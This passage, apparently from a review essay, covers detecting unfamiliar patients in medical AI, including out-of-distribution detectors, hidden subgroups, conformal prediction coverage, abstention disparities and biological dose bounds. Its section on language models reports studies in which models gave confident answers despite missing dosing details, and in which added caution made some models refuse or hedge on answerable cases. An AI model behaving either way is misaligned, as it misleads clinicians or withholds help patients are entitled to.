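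However, a network learns only the features that help with its task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart doesn't require the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A classifier trained to find enlarged hearts in adults may likewise lack features that separate a healthy infant from an adult with an enlarged heart.

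Another method flags a case if the classifier doesn't assign a high probability to any answer. This can't reliably distinguish unfamiliar cases from difficult ones. Li and colleagues tested several versions of this method on 14 image models, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the method also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

Developers can also train several models on the same data, with different random starting points or samples, and measure how much their predictions differ. Neural networks fitted to adult clearance may extrapolate below the adult weight range with slightly different slopes, so their predictions spread further apart as weight falls towards 10 kg. In the random forest, every tree puts the child in the same weight band as the lightest adult. The trees' predictions therefore differ exactly as much for the child as for that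 adult, even though the forest's prediction for the child is nearly four times too high.

More training data can make disagreement between models less useful for detecting unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which estimates uncertainty about a model's internal settings, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. Similarly, data from another million adults could make a group of models agree more closely about children without making their predictions more accurate.

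### Whether an unfamiliar patient gets a wrong prediction

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements can't fix these detectors. The detectors' scores measure whether an input has unusual features or whether a model is uncertain which known answer is correct. Neither establishes that the input came from a different population, and even an input that did may get a correct prediction. The adult program for outlining lungs worked almost as well in adolescents as in adults, so a detector that rejected every adolescent would have withheld useful results.

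The opposite error, failing to flag a patient whose prediction is wrong, is more dangerous. These detectors calculate their scores from the new input, the trained model and the training data, none of which includes the right answer for the new patient. If a classifier receives only the ratio of heart width to chest width, an infant and an adult with the same ratio must get the same score, even if only the adult's heart is enlarged.

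A small number of labelled cases can reveal the problem. Suppose a classifier raises false alarms in 10% of healthy adults and 40% of healthy infants. A hospital could test it on 20 infants known to be healthy and investigate if it flagged five or more. This test would detect the higher rate about 95% of the time. If the true rate in infants were also 10%, the test would cause an unnecessary investigation about 4% of the time.

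Li and colleagues' objection is weaker when developers know in advance which groups are missing. They tested a classifier that had learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" category. It could identify bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice, because the extra category works only for objects similar to its examples. This is a serious limitation for a self-driving car, which may meet objects its developers didn't anticipate, but developers of medical software can anticipate that hospitals will treat children. They could train a separate program to distinguish children's X-rays from adults', using images labelled only with age. That program would flag children as patients for whom nobody had checked the main program's accuracy, though it couldn't show whether the main program was wrong about a particular child.

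### Hidden subgroups

Developers who look only at average accuracy may not notice that a program fails in a subgroup. Suppose a program is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children, and children make up 1.2% of the test cases, which was their share of patients in public image collections. Its overall accuracy would be 94.6%, barely lower than its accuracy in adults.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups that the labels did not identify. It tests three ways to find such groups: adding more detailed labels, looking for patterns among the errors, and using software to group similar images.

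The first way is easy if the data include age, but many public image collections don't record it. A company using them can't calculate its system's accuracy in infants, and may not know whether its training data included any.

Software that groups similar images can find some of these patients, but it usually relies on features the network has learned. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore variations that do not help with the task. Those variations may distinguish the group in which the network fails. The paper also reports that distance-based detectors find stark outliers but have difficulty detecting subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images.

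*Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another method for finding groups when records are incomplete. It also points out that many techniques for improving a model on the group where it performs worst require knowing, at least approximately, who belongs to that group. Keeping each patient's age in the data would be much easier than trying to recover it later.

### Whether language models acknowledge missing information

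Declared ranges are hard to set for a large language model because nobody has a full list of the patients described in its training text. Users therefore depend on the model to flag when it lacks grounds for an answer.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer. One question was how much of a steroid to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining (declining to give a definite answer), and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain internal signals of whether a problem can be solved, but often don't abstain when it can't. These models are now old, but the results show that better reasoning does not automatically lead to more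 caution.

More recent models still vary widely. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen. The right answer to 42 of them was "ambiguous", mostly because a detail such as the time of the last dose was missing. Kousar and colleagues also tried adding a sheet of drug facts, or a checklist that included a reminder to look for missing information:

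| Model | Ambiguous cases recognised | With drug facts | With checklist | Overall accuracy, then with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 2% | 33% | 54%, 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69% | 33% | 95% | 62%, 31% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 79% | 67% | 95% | 55%, 43% |

The drug facts made all eight models more accurate overall but made six of them worse at recognising ambiguous cases. Perhaps a sheet of dosing rules makes a model more likely to apply one even when it lacks the necessary details. The checklist had the opposite effect, and GPT-5.4-mini became so cautious that it would have scored slightly higher by answering "yes" every time.

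Diagnosis involves a similar trade-off. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, told four models to list missing evidence and avoid a definite answer if they had too little evidence. The share of answers that an AI judge rated as unsafely confident fell from 49% to 25%. But in cases with enough information, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

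The size of the benefit is uncertain because AI judges are unreliable. A second judge put the reduction at 13 points instead of 25, and doctors agreed with the second judge in all 46 of the disputed answers they could assess. The first judge was too strict, but the AI judges in another study were too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message. Four AI judges rated the models suitably cautious in 66–84% of answers, while the stricter of two independent doctors did so in 52%.

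Most of these tests remove facts about the patient. A model also needs to detect when the patient's details are complete but the research is missing, as it often is for newborns. The antibiotic cases that Hambrick and colleagues devised come closer to testing this. Claude, the only program that acknowledged uncertainty every time, occasionally declined to recommend a dose. A better test would include some drugs with good data from infants and others with none, and check whether the models gave more warnings about the drugs without data.

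### How people react to warnings

For decades, hospitals have used software that warns doctors about prescriptions, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode 82–97% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 44–89% of those overrides appropriate. One reason doctors gave was that an alert depended on the patient's weight, which was missing from the electronic record.

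An override may mean that the warning was wrong rather than that the doctor ignored it. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss important alerts.

Detectors of unfamiliar patients could easily cause this problem. Suppose five of every 1,000 scans come from infants, and a detector flags 95% of infants and 5% of everyone else. For every 1,000 scans, it will flag about five infants and 50 other patients, so roughly ten of every eleven flags will be false. If the hospital records age, an age check would flag only the infants.

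General disclaimers may help even less. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may stop noticing a repeated disclaimer, or take it as a sign that the system is honest and trust it more. Information about uncertainty can also raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed outlines that an AI program had drawn on spinal scans. When they could also see the program's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is useful if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but if they don't reflect the program's errors on an unfamiliar group, doctors may spend less time checking the patients for whom the program is wrong.

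Some warnings change behaviour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested a program that rated clinicians' decisions green, yellow or red. Among clinicians who used it, the share of visits that began with a red rating fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the comparison group, the share stayed at 45–50%. The clinicians who used the program seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it pointed them out, although a few appeared to stop paying attention towards the end.

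Designers can also make a warning harder to dismiss by accident. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that makes a doctor type an out-of-range dose a second time before the order goes through. This catches typing errors better than an "OK" button, but doctors would quickly tire of it if the ranges were wrong.

Doctors may also find it hard to disregard an AI answer once they have seen it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a program that detects bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted the program when it contradicted their first impression. Experiments suggest that radiologists are more easily influenced than they report. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read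 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

If a program is known to fail in infants, it should withhold its answer for an infant's scan, display a message that the patient is too young and send the scan to a radiologist. The same program may work well for a 16-year-old, so it could show its answer with a short note on how many teenagers its developers tested it on.

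## How far predictions for small groups can be bounded

Even with a warning that an infant is unlike the training data, a doctor needs to know how wrong the program's prediction might be. This requires a range, such as a clearance between 2 and 4 litres an hour, and a reason to trust it. Statisticians judge such ranges by their coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true value.

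### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into ranges with a guaranteed average coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which has four steps:

1. Train the model, and hold back some cases with known outcomes for calibration.
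2. Give each calibration case an error score, such as the gap between the predicted and true values.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × the desired coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new person, report every value that would give an error score no larger than that one.

Suppose a developer calibrates a clearance model on 99 adults and wants 90% coverage. The developer takes the 90th smallest absolute error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 1.2 litres an hour and the model predicts 10 litres an hour for a new patient, the range is 8.8 to 11.2.

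This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ordered by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however the errors are distributed and however accurate the model is, although a bad model will have large errors and so produce wide ranges. For a diagnosis, the same steps give a set of possible answers instead of a range of numbers.

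### What average coverage can hide

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If children are 2% of patients, ranges that contain the true value for 91.8% of adults and no children still have 90% coverage overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a doctor's predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

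Overall coverage limits how low coverage can be in a large group. If overall coverage is 90%, a group that makes up half of all patients must have at least 80% coverage, and a group that makes up a quarter must have at least 60%. A group that makes up 10% or less could have 0% coverage.

The random forest that predicted a clearance of about 8 litres an hour for a one-year-old would fail in this way. The adults' margin of 1.2 would give the child a range of 6.8 to 9.2, well above the 2.1 given by the formula with kidney maturation.

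Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used two forecasting models and the records of 400 people from one research project and 658 from another. For each of nine traits, including age, genetic risk and severity of dementia, they chose one group, usually the one at highest risk, before looking at its coverage. Overall coverage was on target, but groups at high clinical or genetic risk fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Demographic groups were on target on average, though people aged 80 or over fell about 5 points short. The ranges were often misleadingly narrow for the patients whose disease was hardest to forecast.

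### Calibrating within each group

One fix is to calibrate each group separately, so that an infant's range depends only on prediction errors for other infants. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this gives every group the desired coverage, provided the developer defines the groups without looking at the calibration data.

The price is that each group needs enough cases of its own. With 8 infants, the position for 90% coverage is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth error. The method then has to return an infinite range. In general, a finite range requires

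number of cases ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − coverage) − 1

which is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. For a diagnosis, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes, the set for a group below the minimum contains every possible answer. Children made up 1.2% of patients in the public image collections, so a random calibration sample of 1,000 patients would include about 12 children. That is enough for a 90% range for children as a whole, but not for a 95% range, and probably not for a separate range for infants.

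Reaching the minimum doesn't make the coverage reliable either. The guarantee averages over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, but a hospital has to live with the one the developer actually drew. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much coverage varies between samples. For a target of 90%, it gives these ranges for the middle nine-tenths of possible samples:

| Calibration cases | Coverage the hospital may actually get |
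|---|---|
| 9 | 72% to 99% |
| 19 | 77% to 98% |
| 49 | 82% to 96% |
| 99 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

With nine infants, there is about a 13% chance that true coverage is below 80%. Developers can protect against an unrepresentative sample by making the range wider than the basic method requires. If they always set the range by the largest error in the sample, they need 29 cases to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes another modification for the same problem, which it describes as especially serious for safety-critical systems.

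The Alzheimer's forecasts show how badly separate calibration can go in small groups. An infinite range is no use to a doctor, so when a group had too few cases, Zhong and colleagues used its largest observed error instead. The expected coverage is then n ÷ (n + 1), or only 50% with one case and 80% with four. The table gives coverage for one of the models in the 400-person project, with a target of 90%:

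| Group | One range for everyone | Separate calibration | Separate calibration with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a high-risk gene variant | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| More severe dementia | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, ranges calibrated on everyone fell short in 57 of 68 comparisons. In the detailed results, the shortfall rate for those ranges is lower, at 44%, and the rate for separately calibrated ranges is 71%. The 57 therefore seems to count comparisons in which at least one method fell short.

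The main repair by Zhong and colleagues was to make better use of the same patients. They trained each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the patients each time. They could then pool errors from every patient, each measured with a model that had not trained on that patient. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to about 78. They also kept every group's range at least as wide as the range for everyone. For people with more severe dementia, the repaired ranges were about twice as wide as the general one, which probably reflects how uncertain the forecasts for them were.

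Pooling weakens the theoretical guarantee to about 80% coverage for a 90% target, and only on average over everyone. The measured results were much better. But the group with both a high-risk gene variant and more severe dementia still had only about 12 calibration visits, and its coverage was 91% when the target was 95%. With 12 cases, the highest expected coverage is 12/13, or about 92%.

Collecting more patients in the same proportions would help if each group's range is calibrated separately, because the small groups would grow. But the larger groups' errors would still mainly determine a single range for everyone, so that range would remain too narrow for people with severe dementia if their forecasts have unusually large errors.

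### What no method can guarantee

A parent may want a guarantee for their own baby rather than for infants in general. Barber and colleagues explain why nobody can give a useful guarantee for an individual without further assumptions. When people differ on a continuous scale, such as weight, a method that guarantees coverage for each individual must produce ranges of infinite average length if the guarantee has to hold whatever the true relation between traits and outcomes.

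No earlier patient matches a given baby exactly, so the data can't rule out that babies with exactly that weight and age clear the drug a hundred times faster than babies who weigh a gram more. A pharmacologist would dismiss that possibility, but only by assuming that similar babies clear drugs at similar rates.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges miss only 0.5% of patients, so even if all of them are in the same tenth of the population, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. To guarantee 90% coverage in every possible group of at least 2%, a developer would need 99.8% coverage overall, which requires at least 499 calibration cases and probably gives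 very wide ranges. Naming a limited number of groups in advance avoids this problem.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) studies rules that use only a group's own cases and must work for any pattern of errors. It proves that below the minimum number of cases, such a rule has to return the widest possible range, even if the model made no errors in the group's calibration cases. So eight infants whose clearance the model predicted perfectly would still not justify a finite 90% range. The proof does not cover methods that use data from other groups or outside knowledge, so a developer with data from only eight infants needs one or the other to give a finite 90% range.

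*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, with finite data, no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance between groups, even when a perfectly accurate rule exists. However, the theorem is about the ratio between the groups' error rates, and the paper notes that a large ratio may matter little in practice when both rates are tiny.

### Reweighting for a different population

A developer may have plenty of calibration cases, but in proportions that don't match the new population. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to correct for this by giving more weight to prediction errors for the kinds of people who are more common in the new population. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. When they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary 90% ranges contained the true value only 82.2%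 of the time. Reweighting raised this to 90.8%, although in this test they knew the correct weights.

Consider a program calibrated on 980 adults and 20 children that a hospital wants to use for equal numbers of each. Each child's error must then count 25 times and each adult's about half. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common formula for how many equally weighted cases would be as informative:

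effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Here it is about 78, so most of the benefit of having 1,000 cases is lost. At a hospital that treats only children, the adults' weight would be zero and the developer would have only 20 cases to use.

If the calibration data include no newborns, reweighting can't help, because there are no errors from newborns to count more heavily. The proof explicitly excludes this situation. It also requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, and for warfarin in children it did not.

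### Groups that overlap

A baby can be premature and also have obesity and kidney disease. Calibrating predictions separately for every combination of traits soon leaves almost nobody in each group, because just ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to meet a target in every broad group at once without splitting the data so finely.

Multicalibration is the best-known approach for predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have the disease. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups, which may overlap. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models. The developer lists traits, such as age and country, and does not have to define the groups. The program uses decision trees to look for combinations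 of traits and predicted probabilities where the predictions are too high or too low, and corrects those predictions. Because a correction in one place can cause errors elsewhere, the program repeats the process until results on held-back data stop improving.

In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard correction that ignores groups on 24 of 27 models. It also reduced a common measure of calibration error on 86% of more than 120 other models. These results show that multicalibration is practical and often improves a model overall. They provide much less evidence about tiny groups, because the measures are averages over all of a model's users.

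The bound also depends on the definition of multicalibration. A common version multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the population. If a model gives every child a 50% chance of disease when the true rate is 10%, and children are 2% of cases, the error counts as 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. Tax and colleagues use a stricter tolerance for smaller groups, but they measure how strong the evidence is that a group's predictions are wrong, and a dozen children can't provide much evidence.

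*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a similar method for ranges, by Jung and colleagues. It starts with a common margin and adds or subtracts an amount for each group a person belongs to. If the common margin is 1.0, and infants get 0.5 more and people with obesity get 0.3 more, an infant with obesity gets 1.8. The developer can estimate these amounts without data from many infants with obesity, but only by assuming that the two effects are additive. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that coverage was accurate with its own method and with an earlier one designed for groups. Coverage was worse with standard conformal prediction and with a method that calibrates on a person's nearest neighbours.

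Prediction ranges can have accurate coverage and still be wide. In the Alzheimer's forecasts, Zhong and colleagues compared their repairs with an established method for overlapping groups and found almost the same coverage. But for one forecasting model, the established method's 95% ranges in the groups at high clinical risk were typically 1.68 times as wide as the general range, while the repaired ranges were typically 1.42 times as wide.

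Aldirawi and Guo analysed two exact approaches. A developer can calibrate each group separately and give a person every answer allowed by any group they belong to, or can calibrate the combined set directly. Combining separate sets tends to include more answers than necessary. Direct calibration can produce smaller sets, but it uses one threshold for everyone, which a difficult group can raise. Neither approach was always better in their experiments.

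A developer can also share calibration data between people with similar prediction errors, whichever groups they belong to. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find such people. Coverage differed less between groups than with existing methods, and the prediction sets were of similar or smaller size. The proof still guarantees only average coverage. Whether an infant's predicted range is right depends on whether the program has matched the infant with people whose errors are similar, much as borrowing from adult trials depends on how similar children and adults are.

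### When abstention makes matters worse

A program can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a doctor. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining often widened the gaps in accuracy between groups.

The tests used five collections of images and text in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One collection contained chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid and no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

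In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. In a test of recognising hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more often. Many of the model's wrong answers in that group had high confidence, so abstaining on low-confidence cases removed correct answers and left those errors in place.

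The following invented example shows how this could happen with 100 adults and 100 infants:

| Prediction | Adults | Infants |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 60 | 20 |
| Right but unsure | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong but unsure | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong and confident | 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the program always answers | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 97% | 40% |

If infants were 2% of patients, overall accuracy would rise from 89% to 96%, and a developer could easily report this as a success. The classifiers in the heart-size experiment might behave similarly. A classifier trained on adults is likely to assign a healthy infant a higher probability of abnormality the larger the infant's heart looks relative to the chest.

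Jones and colleagues had more success when they used a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. Abstention then improved accuracy in all of the groups. The method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and it can't work for a group with no training cases.

Abstention can also leave a group without the benefits of a program. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining is not neutral. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases raised the accuracy of one income-prediction model from 78% to 83% but reduced fairness between demographic groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the risk of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse not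 to serve certain people.

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group can even out how often a program abstains. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly. With one threshold for everyone, the models abstained on 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributed this gap to how hard the pupils' answers were to predict, and so did not consider it unfair. Equal rates are also a poor goal in medicine if a program is less accurate in infants, because it should then abstain on infants more often.

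*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) suggests a different rule for yes-or-no predictions. If there is too little data on a small group to settle the answer, the program uses evidence from the broader groups that contain the group. It abstains only if the data are strong enough to reject both answers. This avoids penalising people for belonging to a small group, but it would be dangerous for newborns. Their broader group, "patients", is mostly adults, so a lack of data on newborns is itself a good reason to abstain.

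### Bounds from biology

Knowledge of the body can limit a prediction even when a group has no calibration cases. If a drug leaves the body only by kidney filtration, its clearance can't exceed the filtration rate. In a term newborn, that rate is about 2 to 4 ml a minute, or 0.12 to 0.24 litres an hour. A developer could therefore cap the model's predicted clearance for term newborns at about 0.24 litres an hour, without a blood sample from any newborn given the drug.

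This cap assumes that the liver does not break the drug down and that the kidneys only filter it, without also pumping it into the urine. Someone has to check both assumptions. The filtration rate also comes from measurements in other newborns, some of whom will have filtered faster than the rate used. The cap sets no lower limit on clearance, so if a sick newborn clears only 0.05 litres an hour, a dose based on 0.24 would produce nearly five times the intended exposure.

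Physical limits can also be too loose to be useful. The liver can't clear more blood than flows through it, which is about 90 litres an hour in the earlier adult example. If a drug's true clearance is 9 litres an hour, a prediction could be ten times too high and still fall within that limit.

Developers can also require a model's predictions to move in one direction, for instance by never letting predicted clearance rise as weight falls. This rule excludes absurd predictions but does not make the remaining ones accurate. The random forest's flat predictions already satisfied it, and they were far too high for newborns.

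Some such rules are false. For some drugs, toddlers clear more per kilogram than adults do, so a model built on the assumption that clearance per kilogram rises steadily as organs mature would underdose them.

A full formula for size and maturity gives much tighter predictions because it assumes much more. If a 70 kg adult clears a drug by filtration at 4 litres an hour, the formula predicts 0.15 litres an hour for a 3.5 kg newborn. A developer could get a range by varying the uncertain parts. Powers of weight from 0.63 to 0.78 and kidney maturity from 25% to 35% of adult function give predictions from 0.10 to 0.21 litres an hour. Nobody has checked how often such ranges contain the true value, so the coverage of this one is unknown. Varying the two parts separately can also exaggerate the uncertainty, because the earlier kidney models paired the lower maturity figure with the lower power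 and so gave nearly the same predictions for newborns.

Even a range derived from a mechanistic model becomes very wide when the biology is poorly understood. For example, published estimates of the activity of the liver enzyme CYP1A2 in one-year-olds differ more than fourfold.

### Combining biology with calibration

Conformal prediction works with any model, so developers can calibrate a biological formula the same way they would a neural network. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) similarly proposes combining conformal prediction with a causal model based on physics.

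Suppose researchers measure the same drug's clearance in nine newborns who each weigh about 3.5 kg, and the values run from 0.1 to 0.2 litres an hour. They measure error as a ratio, so predicting double or half the true value counts the same. A random forest fitted to adults would predict about 3.2 for every baby, so its largest error is a factor of 32. The formula predicts 0.15, and its largest error is a factor of 1.5. With nine cases, the largest error sets the 90% range:

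| Model | Prediction | 90% range, litres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.2 | 0.10 to 102 |
| Size and maturity formula | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Both ranges have the same guarantee, which holds even if the formula is wrong. The narrower range is based on biology, but the evidence for its coverage comes from the nine newborns. With such a small sample, the true coverage of either range could easily be below 80%.

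A doctor can use the prediction only if its range is narrow enough. If the true clearance lies within the formula's range, a dose based on 0.15 would give a newborn about 0.7 to 1.5 times the intended exposure. For many drugs, a doctor could start with that dose and adjust it after measuring the blood level. The forest's range is consistent with almost any dose, so a program that relied on it should abstain.
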